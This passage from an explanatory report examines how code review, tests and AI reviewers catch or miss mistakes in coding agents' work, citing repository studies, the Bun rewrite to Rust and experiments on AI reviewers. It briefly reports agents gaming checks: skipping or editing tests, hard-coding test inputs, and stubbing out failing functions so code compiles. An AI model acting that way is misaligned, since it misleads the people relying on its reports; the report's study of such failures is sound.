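| Neither the kind of mistake nor the label matters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the last pattern appeared, the explanation that AI code simply contains more mistakes would become more plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it directly because it fixes the number of mistakes.

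The hardest part would be making the two kinds of mistake equally difficult to spot. Suppose the human mistake is an off-by-one error and the AI mistake is a call to an invented field, hidden by a mock that supplies it. Reviewers might find fewer of the invented fields because they don't expect them, or just because looking up the documentation is tedious. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could first tell a separate group exactly what kind of mistake to look for. If that group found both mistakes equally often, a gap among reviewers without the hint would be good evidence that expectations matter.

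The researchers would also have to check that the AI mistake is unexpected, for example by asking other reviewers how likely a colleague or an agent is to make each mistake. Command injection would probably fail this check.

Several other details would affect the result:

- Some changes should contain no planted mistake. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers who find more bugs are also raising more false alarms.
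- The order should vary, because a reviewer who finds one strange mistake may start looking for others, as happened with the null parameters in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues.
- Reviewers should have a realistic time limit, so that looking for one kind of mistake leaves less time for the other.
- Eye tracking for at least some participants would help to distinguish those who never looked at the faulty line from those who looked at it and saw nothing wrong.
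- The code's style should be the same in all four versions. A further experiment could vary it to test whether tidy code makes reviewers relax.

The experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first pattern in the table, in which the label closes a gap of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 340 reviews of each version, or roughly 1,360 in total, assuming all reviews are independent. The Microsoft experiment collected 1,788 reviews. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number needed.

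The planted AI mistakes should also come from agents that teams currently use. Mistakes collected from real pull requests would be realistic but harder to match with human ones. Researchers could match them more easily by writing the AI mistakes by hand, but they might then be testing a stereotype of how AI fails.

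## What repository records show about review and later fixes

Repository records show whether anyone left a review on a change, and whether somebody later fixed, removed or undid the code. They cover hundreds of thousands of changes in real projects, where reviewers have deadlines and other work. They can't replace a controlled experiment, because nobody assigns changes to people and agents at random.

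### How much review people do

The most detailed record comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software firm. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm reached that goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

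The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Human review became less common, and automated review largely took its place.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
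| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change, because the total tripled. Combining the figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number on which a reviewer wrote a comment rose too, by about two thirds, but there were more reviewers to write them. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, and roughly doubled their silent approvals. In other words, people commented about as much as before, on a much larger body of code. (A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reader may have nothing to say.)

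Reviewers at this company don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. This fits surveys in which reviewers say they want more evidence for AI-written changes, though the labeled pull requests might also have involved harder tasks. Either way, the decline in human review seems to have come from the growing volume of changes.

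AIDev is a widely used dataset of pull requests made to public GitHub projects from December 2024 to July 2025 by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found that 61% had no review of any kind. Most of these came from repositories for which the dataset has no human pull requests. The results are quite different in repositories that had both. The last three rows below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

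| | Agent pull requests (9,616) | Human pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Any review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments per pull request, excluding commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People took part in reviews of agent and human pull requests about equally often, but they made fewer remarks about the agents' work. About a quarter of their comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as asking it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human ones. The researchers' category for the remaining comments includes remarks like "thanks", so not all of them are serious criticism.

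Someone may have read the code even if the repository records no review. A developer who asks an agent for a change may read the result and merge it without leaving a comment. This could make agents' work look less supervised than it is, because the developer who requested the change is in effect also its reviewer.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides more recent figures from open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. About 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use were reviewed, both in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and in the three quarters to June 2026. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use. Weighting the figures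 by contributor removed this gap, so it probably comes from a small number of prolific people.

The lowest review rates were for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which the researchers call fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, or about 40% in a fixed set of repositories. The definition depends only on volume, so fleet operators are not necessarily heavy users of agents, and the rate for such accounts was already only about 50% in early 2024.

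By June 2026, human review comments per thousand changed lines had also fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46% for the rest. The second group surely includes some AI-written code, because AI use was detectable only where it left a trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so the rate would have fallen considerably even if reviewers had written the same number of comments.

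### Later fixes

If reviewers let more mistakes through, developers should have more to fix after merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tested this with merged pull requests from AIDev repositories that had at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). For each one, they searched for a later pull request that:

- merged in the same repository within 30 days,
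- had the dataset's tag for a fix, and
- edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files that nearly every change touches.

This search found a candidate fix for 22.9% of agent pull requests, but a later change to the same file doesn't necessarily correct the earlier one. The researchers had an LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, judge whether the later change fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. Only 4.5% of agent pull requests had a verified fix. A human checker agreed with 27 of 30 positive verdicts on agent pull requests and 27 of 30 on human ones, so the LLM doesn't seem to have been biased against agents.

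To compare agents with people, the researchers limited both groups to the same period. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%). Because some projects find and fix bugs faster than others, the researchers then compared the two groups within each of the 218 repositories that had both. In that comparison, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative difference is large, but the raw rates differ by only about 13 pull requests per 1,000.

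The comparison within repositories doesn't adjust for the size or type of task. It also can't distinguish a change with more mistakes from one whose mistakes are found sooner. For about 70% of the verified fixes to agent pull requests, the agent that wrote the original change also wrote the fix. A developer may have an agent merge a rough version of a feature on Monday and correct it on Wednesday, which counts as a follow-up fix, whereas corrections a person makes over the same three days within a single pull request don't.

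He and colleagues also looked for later fixes, and found no significant excess when they compared fixes with new features. After a pull request with the AI label merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after an unlabelled one, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. A bug in the earlier change wouldn't lead to more new features, so the researchers concluded that these authors were busier. They estimated the excess of fixes over features at 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78).

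The two results can both be right. The p-value reported by He and colleagues implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.8 to +2.4 percentage points, which includes the 1.3-point difference that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. The company data also don't link fixes to particular files. A bug fix followed 45.5% of pull requests within a week, and most of those fixes were presumably unrelated to the earlier change. Even with the stricter search by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, only about one in five agent pull requests with a candidate fix had a verified one. That many unrelated fixes could easily hide a real increase.

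However, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the researchers' model estimates that a developer at the company opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

### Reverts and removed code

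A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused problems. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found a revert rate of 11.5% for human pull requests in AIDev. The rates for agents ranged from about half that to nearly 1.3 times that. The table lists the agents' revert rates alongside their rates of verified fixes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

| Agent | Revert within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
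|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate, so a team choosing the safest agent would get opposite advice from the two columns. (The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 153 and 63 pull requests.)

Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if, within the next 90 days, any commit to the file it changed most had a message indicating a revert. That commit might undo somebody else's work, so a faultless change to a busy file can count as reverted. The comparison group is also a problem because the human pull requests all came from 810 repositories where agents were active too, while only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from those repositories. Codex's low revert rate could therefore mean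 that it writes more reliable code, that people give it easier tasks, or that its users tend to work in less active projects.

At the company with the doubling target, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests as AI use grew. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers often fix a minor bug without undoing the change that introduced it, and they can't revert a mistake that nobody has noticed.

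Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, measured the removal of functions and classes, a broader measure. Later changes removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.1% of those that people had added. The removed code had lasted a median of 3 days when agents had added it and 34 days when people had.

Removed code wasn't necessarily faulty. Agents did more documentation and testing work, which tends to change quickly, and the researchers didn't compare agents and people within the same repositories. In one case they describe, an agent's documentation change added a function that another pull request removed two days later. The removal may have been a correction or just routine tidying of an example.

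### Why studies of the same code disagree

Other researchers measure how long each line of code survives before somebody changes or deletes it. They disagree about whether agent code lasts for a longer or shorter time than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, 2026) investigated how much of this disagreement comes from the way researchers measure survival. They started with 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories and ran 88 analyses, varying nine choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether renaming a variable counts as a change.

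Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely lines written by agents and by people are to change at any given moment, if they haven't changed already. A ratio of 0.8 means that an agent's line is 20% less likely to change at that moment than a person's.

Three of the choices show how easily a result can shift:

- **Copied and generated files.** Many projects store copies of other people's packages in their own repositories. About 34% of the human lines were in copied or generated files, compared with under 4% of the agent lines, and updating one package can change thousands of these lines at once. With such files included and every line counted equally, later commits changed 50% of human lines and 23% of agent lines. Without them, the human figure fell to 30% and the agent figure stayed at 23%.
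- **Lines that change together.** Treating each line as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is, because one decision to rewrite a module can alter hundreds of lines. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that its code changed sooner than human code when the researchers treated lines as independent. Only 3 did so when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, which is no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.
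- **Sorting changes by purpose.** In an earlier study, the team used keywords in commit messages to infer why somebody had changed a line. One keyword was "auth", which also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. With that error, 30% of the changes to agent code appeared to be preventive maintenance, compared with 19% for human code.

Some conclusions were more consistent across analyses. Code from the agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot in this sample, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all of the analyses. No analysis within repositories found a difference between how long Devin's code and human code lasted. When Rahman and colleagues applied five published study designs to their own data, they could change the result of each one by changing a single choice.

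The higher fix rate for agents may still be real. Rahman and colleagues mostly studied whether code changed for any reason, and code can last longer on average while still needing more urgent repairs. In another study they describe, Xia and Miller found that agent and human lines changed at similar rates, but agent lines received more corrective changes. That finding also depended on how the researchers sorted changes by purpose.

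How long code survives unchanged is a poor measure of missed mistakes. A line may stay the same because it is correct, nobody uses it, or it contains a bug that nobody has found. If reviewers and users both overlook a mistake, the code looks more durable because nobody fixes it.

The public studies by Duma, Takerngsaksiri, Kraishan, Pham and Rahman and their colleagues are not fully independent. They all use the AIDev dataset, so an error in how it identifies agents could affect all of them. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 supposedly human pull requests created by bots or AI agents. The dataset also ends in July 2025, several generations of coding models ago.

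### Three causes with the same result

Even if everyone agreed on how to count later fixes, the total wouldn't show why the mistakes got through, as in the earlier example of an hour's review. Other counts can help. The table gives made-up figures for 1,000 changes in each row.

| | Mistakes before review | Changes a person reads | Mistakes readers catch in those changes | Caught in review | Left after merging |
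|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| Agents make more mistakes | 150 | 80% | 50% | 60 | 90 |
| People read fewer of the agents' changes | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 | 90 |
| Agents make mistakes that readers don't expect | 100 | 80% | 12.5% | 10 | 90 |

In all three agent rows, 90 mistakes remain in the code instead of 60. Counting the mistakes that reviewers caught would identify the row where agents make more mistakes, but the other two rows would still look the same. To tell those two apart, the researcher needs to know which changes people read.

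Even that may not be enough, because reviewers can open every change and only skim it. To tell skimming from a wrong mental model, the researcher also needs to know the type of each mistake, as in the proposed experiment with planted mistakes.

In repositories with both human and agent authors, people took part in reviewing agent and human pull requests about equally often, yet agents' merged work was followed by more verified fixes. A lack of human reviewers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But people wrote fewer comments on agents' pull requests, so they may have read them less closely. The findings on participation and fixes also come from different selections of AIDev repositories.

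Comparing changes that got more review with those that got less doesn't show whether review prevents later fixes. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues pooled all the agent pull requests, those that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within repositories, after adjusting for the number of files, the relationship reversed, and a pull request with ten times as many review items, such as comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because riskier changes get more review, as with Chromium's files, and surely not because review causes bugs.

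### What a team would have to record

A company could collect better data than researchers can get from public repositories. It would need at least the following:

- **What people read.** The review tool could log which files a reviewer opened and for how long. This wouldn't prove that the reviewer understood them, but it would identify code that nobody had looked at.
- **What review caught.** Reviewers could mark comments that identify a real mistake. At present, a mistake caught in review often leaves only a remark and a revised line.
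- **Where later bugs came from.** For each bug fix, somebody could find the change that introduced the bug and record whether a person or an agent had written those lines.
- **How expected each mistake was.** Developers who don't know the author could describe the type of mistake and rate how likely they would have thought it. They should do this for the mistakes that review caught as well as those it missed.
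- **What nobody has found yet.** A second team could examine a random sample of merged changes very thoroughly. Without this, the company knows only about mistakes that have already caused trouble or caught somebody's eye, and the strangest ones may be underrepresented.

Others have already proposed parts of this. Bodkin and colleagues describe a suggestion by Chan and colleagues that organizations look back at their defects and at how much human and automated review the faulty work had received. They also suggest using logs of developers' sessions with agents to measure how often and how long people inspect the output. They note that most of their proposed measures have not yet been piloted.

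Difficult changes attract more review, and better records wouldn't solve that problem. A team could avoid it by randomly choosing which of its agents' changes get a full human review and which go through the usual process. If the fully reviewed changes had clearly fewer bugs, the extra review would be worthwhile. If they had nearly as many, the team could check whether the bugs that careful reviewers missed were of a kind those reviewers hadn't expected.

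## Tests, specifications and AI reviewers as further checks

If careful readers miss mistakes because they don't expect them, asking them to read more carefully has limited value. The team also needs checks that don't depend on what readers expect.

An additional check helps most when it is as likely to catch the mistakes reviewers don't expect as the ones they do. Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 50. One tool catches 60, but reviewers had already caught 48 of those, so it adds only 12. A second tool catches only 40, but is equally likely to catch a mistake whether or not a reviewer would expect it. It should find about 20 of the 50 that reviewers missed, which makes it the better addition. Static analysis is often like the first tool, because its rules mostly cover known kinds of fault.

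### Testing a rule instead of examples

Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a sum of money equally among payees. Most sums don't divide evenly, so the function has to hand out the leftover cents. If three payees share 100.00, two get 33.33 and one gets 33.34. The function does this correctly for up to four payees, the number in its documentation, but drops the leftover cents when there are five or more.

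The agent's tests pass for one payee and for three. A reviewer might well approve the function, because someone who knows how to share out leftover cents would have little reason to stop at four payees. But when seven payees share 100.00, each gets 14.28, for a total of 99.96, so 0.04 is missing.

A property-based test could catch this. Instead of listing expected answers, the tester writes a rule that should always hold, such as "the shares add up to the total", and a tool tries it on many generated inputs. With random sums and 1 to 20 payees, the rule fails whenever there are at least five payees and the sum doesn't divide evenly. A random sum divides evenly among n payees about one time in n, so the share of trials that fail is

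(1/20) × [(1 − 1/5) + (1 − 1/6) + … + (1 − 1/20)] ≈ 72%.

The chance that ten trials in a row would all pass is about 1 in 400,000.

The tester only needed to know what it means to split a sum, and didn't have to think of seven payees or guess how an agent might go wrong. But expectations can still affect a property-based test through the choice of inputs. The tester chose the range of 1 to 20, and if they had copied the limit of four from the documentation, the test would never have failed.

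Random inputs can also miss several kinds of fault:

- **Faults on rare inputs.** If the function failed only when the sum was exactly 655.36, and the tool chose from a million possible sums, 100 trials would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the fault.
- **Faults that the rule allows.** A function that gives all the money to one payee also satisfies the rule. The tester would need another rule, such as "no two shares differ by more than one cent".
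- **Faults on inputs the tool never generates.** If the tool produces only positive sums, it can't reveal that the function mishandles refunds.

### Other sources of correct answers

Every test needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct. Testing methods differ largely in which oracle they use, and the oracle determines which mistakes they can miss.

| Method | Oracle | What it tends to miss |
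|---|---|---|
| Example-based test | Answers that somebody worked out in advance | Cases nobody thought of |
| Property-based test | A general rule | Faults that satisfy the rule, and rare inputs |
| Differential test | Another program that should give the same output | Faults that both programs share |
| Mutation test | The existing tests, run on deliberately altered code | Behaviour that nobody wrote code for |

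In differential testing, a tool gives the same inputs to two programs and compares the outputs. For the payee function, the second program could be a slow but simple version that deals out the money one cent at a time. When a team rewrites a program, it can use the old version as the second program. But if an agent writes both programs from the same misunderstanding, their outputs will match even though they are wrong.

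Mutation testing checks the tests rather than the program. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "four or fewer payees" with "three or fewer", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they don't check the behaviour that changed. The agent's two tests would pass after this change, which would draw somebody's attention to the limit and might make them wonder why it exists. The method is less useful when the agent has left something out, because the tool can only change code that exists.

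### When the agent writes or changes the tests

Developers often ask a coding agent to write both the code and its tests, so the same mistake can appear in both, as with the invented exchange-rate service. In the payee example, the agent might write a test that expects 99.96.

Such tests are still worth having. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied the development of a 21,000-line tool for which Claude wrote all the code and all 1,467 tests. In 14.3% of the steps in which Claude generated code, it made a real error that the tests caught before it committed the change. These errors don't appear in commit histories, so studies based on those histories underestimate how useful AI-written tests are. But the 14.3% doesn't show how many errors the tests missed.

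There is some evidence that AI-written tests have consistent blind spots. Zietsman (2026) describes a 2025 study in which the errors of LLM-written test suites clustered tightly, while people's errors varied widely. The suites concentrated on mistakes that LLMs make and neglected those that human programmers make. An agent's tests may therefore be better at catching its own typical slips than other faults, but they are least likely to help when the agent has misunderstood the task.

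An agent can also make failing tests pass without fixing the code. It could delete a test, mark it to be skipped, change the expected answer, or write code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answer. CI would then report success, but this would no longer be good evidence that the program works.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates the question of whether a check ran properly on the right version of the code from whether its oracle distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Skipping a test is a failure of the first kind, and changing the expected answer is a failure of the second. A team can guard against skipped tests by counting how many ran. It can guard against altered tests by running them from a copy that the agent can't edit and having a person approve any change to an existing test. Tests that the agent never sees also make it harder to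 write code that works only on the test inputs.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Tests can also check too little even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with tests that decide whether a patch resolves each issue. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

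The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR (a research organization that evaluates AI systems) therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' test-passing patches.

This doesn't mean half of the patches were wrong. Some broke other code or didn't fix the issue, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

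In this study, failing the tests was better evidence that a patch was wrong than passing them was that it was right. Maintainers reviewed some failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. A team could reasonably return a failing patch to the agent without a person reading it, but a passing patch still needs other checks.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

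Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, and at the peak about 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

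Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is an interested party. There is some outside support for his claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been running on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust.

The existing test suite made the project feasible. It was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the translation after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped.

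People could read only part of the code. The change added just over a million lines, so reading all of it in 11 days would have meant about one line per second, day and night. Sumner read the agents' guide for translating each Zig pattern, monitored their output, and compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side. He also checked that AI reviewers were catching differences between the two.

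These reviewers were separate copies of Claude. At least two were told to look for bugs in each change, and they saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. In one case, the code gave a library a piece of memory to close later, then freed the memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found the bug. Sumner doesn't report how many bugs the reviewers caught.

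When Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which would have passed if compiling had been the only check. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within a few hours.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. Four of them show what the tests had missed:

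| Fault | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| A necessary step disappeared, which broke automatic reloading of web pages during development | Only in release builds, since debug builds still included the step |
| The program crashed while reading text | When text in a format called UTF-16 had an odd number of bytes |
| A limit on the number of stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272 | In very large projects |
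| A package name appeared as "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" | When one interactive command displayed names as links |

Sumner says most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the missing step was inside an assertion, a check that the program makes on itself while running. Zig carries out the step even in release builds, but the Rust version of the assertion is removed from those builds, along with the step inside it. Someone comparing the two versions would see matching lines and have little reason to suspect a fault.

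These faults show how code that looks right can mislead a reviewer. They don't show that Claude's mistakes are unlike a person's, because a human translator could easily have made them too. The file-name limit is different. A comment next to it described the number as a temporary stand-in, so anyone who read that line carefully would have had a warning.

More varied tests would have caught some of these faults. Testing both versions with random UTF-16 text would quickly have revealed the crash, because about half of the inputs would have had an odd number of bytes. But random tests would hardly ever create more than 270,272 file names.

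After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and other structured text. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and favours those that reach new parts of the program. The 100 billion runs led to around 15 pull requests with fixes. Fuzzers usually detect crashes, so they would probably have missed the extra "r" in "oxfmtr".

The count of 19 includes only faults found within about two months. Even with more than a million checks, the test suite had also missed problems in the old version, since Sumner says the Rust release fixes 128 bugs that are present in the last Zig release.

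### AI reviewers without a specification

Many teams now also have an AI model review most changes, as did the company that set out to double its pull requests. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read every file, but if it sees only the code, it has to guess what the code is supposed to do. Zietsman argues that this makes the review circular, because the reviewer checks the code against itself rather than against anyone's intentions.

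He tested the argument in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. AI models reviewed each function five times without a specification. For comparison, he ran executable scenarios, which are short descriptions of required behaviour that a tool runs as tests. For example, if pages are counted from 0, a scenario might state that page 1 of a ten-item list with five items per page should contain items 6 to 10.

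The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error and a wrong leap-year rule. Claude and the scenarios each caught all of them in every run.

In the second, the code broke a convention from a particular field. Claude found three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, a function that used the wrong formula to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five runs, it instead questioned whether the data was sorted and declared the calculation correct.

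The third experiment used four reviewers and new bugs, which again involved conventions from particular fields. The table shows how many of the five runs found each bug.

| Convention that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
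| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this and stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rule. Gemini always found the mistake, so a second reviewer from another company would have helped. No reviewer found the medical coding bug.

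The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but that was almost guaranteed because each scenario targeted a known, planted bug. A real team would have to write scenarios without knowing where the bugs were. The experiments are also far too small to estimate detection rates. They do show that several models can consistently miss the same mistake when nothing in the code reveals it.

Human reviewers can miss such mistakes for the same reason, unless they know the field. An AI reviewer would have even more trouble with a rule from a company's internal policy, because the rule might not appear in any model's training data. Someone at the company might know the rule and could write it down as a scenario.

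Giving an AI reviewer a written specification probably helps, though it is less reliable than running a test. In the first attempt at the second experiment, the functions' descriptions stated the correct conventions. Zietsman replaced them because Claude could compare the code with the description. However, he cites Jin and Chen (2025), who found that LLMs often misjudge whether code meets requirements written in ordinary language, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse.

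### AI reviewers and plausible-but-wrong patches

A larger experiment tested AI reviewers on patches that coding agents had written. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Their final labels, based mainly on a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS, classed 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

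Three models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the text of the issue, so they knew what the patch was for. They could also read the rest of the code and write and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 2 / 2 / 2 |
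| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. All three models did better at higher effort, although almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium. At low effort, Opus sometimes accepted a patch without first writing any reasoning.

A reviewer this imperfect can still be worthwhile. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed all of them at high effort, about 9% of the patches it accepted would be wrong. Each review cost about 12 cents on average.

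The acceptance rates might make the reviewers look worse than they were, because the stricter tests may require more than the issues did. In a later check, Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and that it clearly did for only six. Opus accepted one of those six at medium and high effort. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and no person verified these judgements.

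The written comments were often more useful than the verdicts. The three models accepted wrong patches in 290 reviews, and in 111 of these (38%) the comments named the defect that made the patch wrong. A team that reads only the verdicts would miss this information. For important changes, a person could read the comments even after an approval and decide whether any problem they describe matters.

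AI reviewers may also be misled by their own expectations. Django's official fixes are public, and Opus could reproduce many of them from memory. In reviews that seemed to rely on memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Perhaps it approved patches that resembled the fix it remembered, much as a human reviewer relaxes when code looks familiar. But issues with well-remembered fixes may also be harder to review, so memory isn't necessarily the cause.

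The main analysis of Opus followed a preregistered plan. The Sonnet and Haiku comparisons and the analyses of comments and memory were exploratory. The researchers develop a tool that uses this kind of AI review to accept or reject changes, so they had reason to hope for better results than they found.

### Shared misses

Adding another reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same mistakes. In the earlier example of an hour's review, the reviewer missed an unexpected mistake with probability 0.61. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate but misses mistakes independently, the chance that both miss a given unexpected mistake is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 0.61.

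Real reviewers are usually somewhere in between. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 13. They actually both missed 21, so adding Haiku to Opus would have caught only five more wrong patches. (Some of this overlap may be sensible agreement, if the stricter tests were wrong to fail those patches.)

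*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measures how much observers' errors overlap by calculating the effective number of observers, which is how many independent observers would all fail together as often as the real ones do. If each observer is wrong with probability p and all of them are wrong together with probability q, this number is ln q / ln p. For three observers, it ranges from 1, if they always fail together, to 3, if their errors are independent.

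Language models read records of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, rather than code, and had to work out which of two conventions each player used to interpret hints. The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the others had given no evidence of their convention.

| Three copies of | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
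| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The better model made far fewer mistakes, but its copies shared most of them. When one copy of Opus misread a player, three others also did 78% of the time. Running Opus at maximum effort used 13 times as many tokens but made it no more accurate on these players, and three copies were still worth only 1.10 observers.

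Mixing models helped somewhat. A team drawn from four Claude models had an effective number of 1.48 observers, and one drawn from three Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini had 1.63. However, a higher effective number doesn't always make a team better. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini had the highest number but were wrong together more often than any other team, because each copy was less accurate.

If these numbers applied to the mistake that a reviewer misses with probability 0.61, three such reviewers would all miss it with a probability between 0.44 and 0.58, compared with 0.23 for three independent ones. The exact figures are not reliable for code, because the overlap depends on the task. By the same formula, Opus and Haiku together were equivalent to about 1.35 independent reviewers, out of a possible 2, in the Django reviews, though this estimate comes from only 55 patches.

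The payee rule can miss a mistake if it is too weak or its inputs are too narrow, but unlike a reviewer, it is not affected by how convincing the code looks. A team with one good AI reviewer may therefore gain more from a few such rules than from a second copy of the same reviewer.

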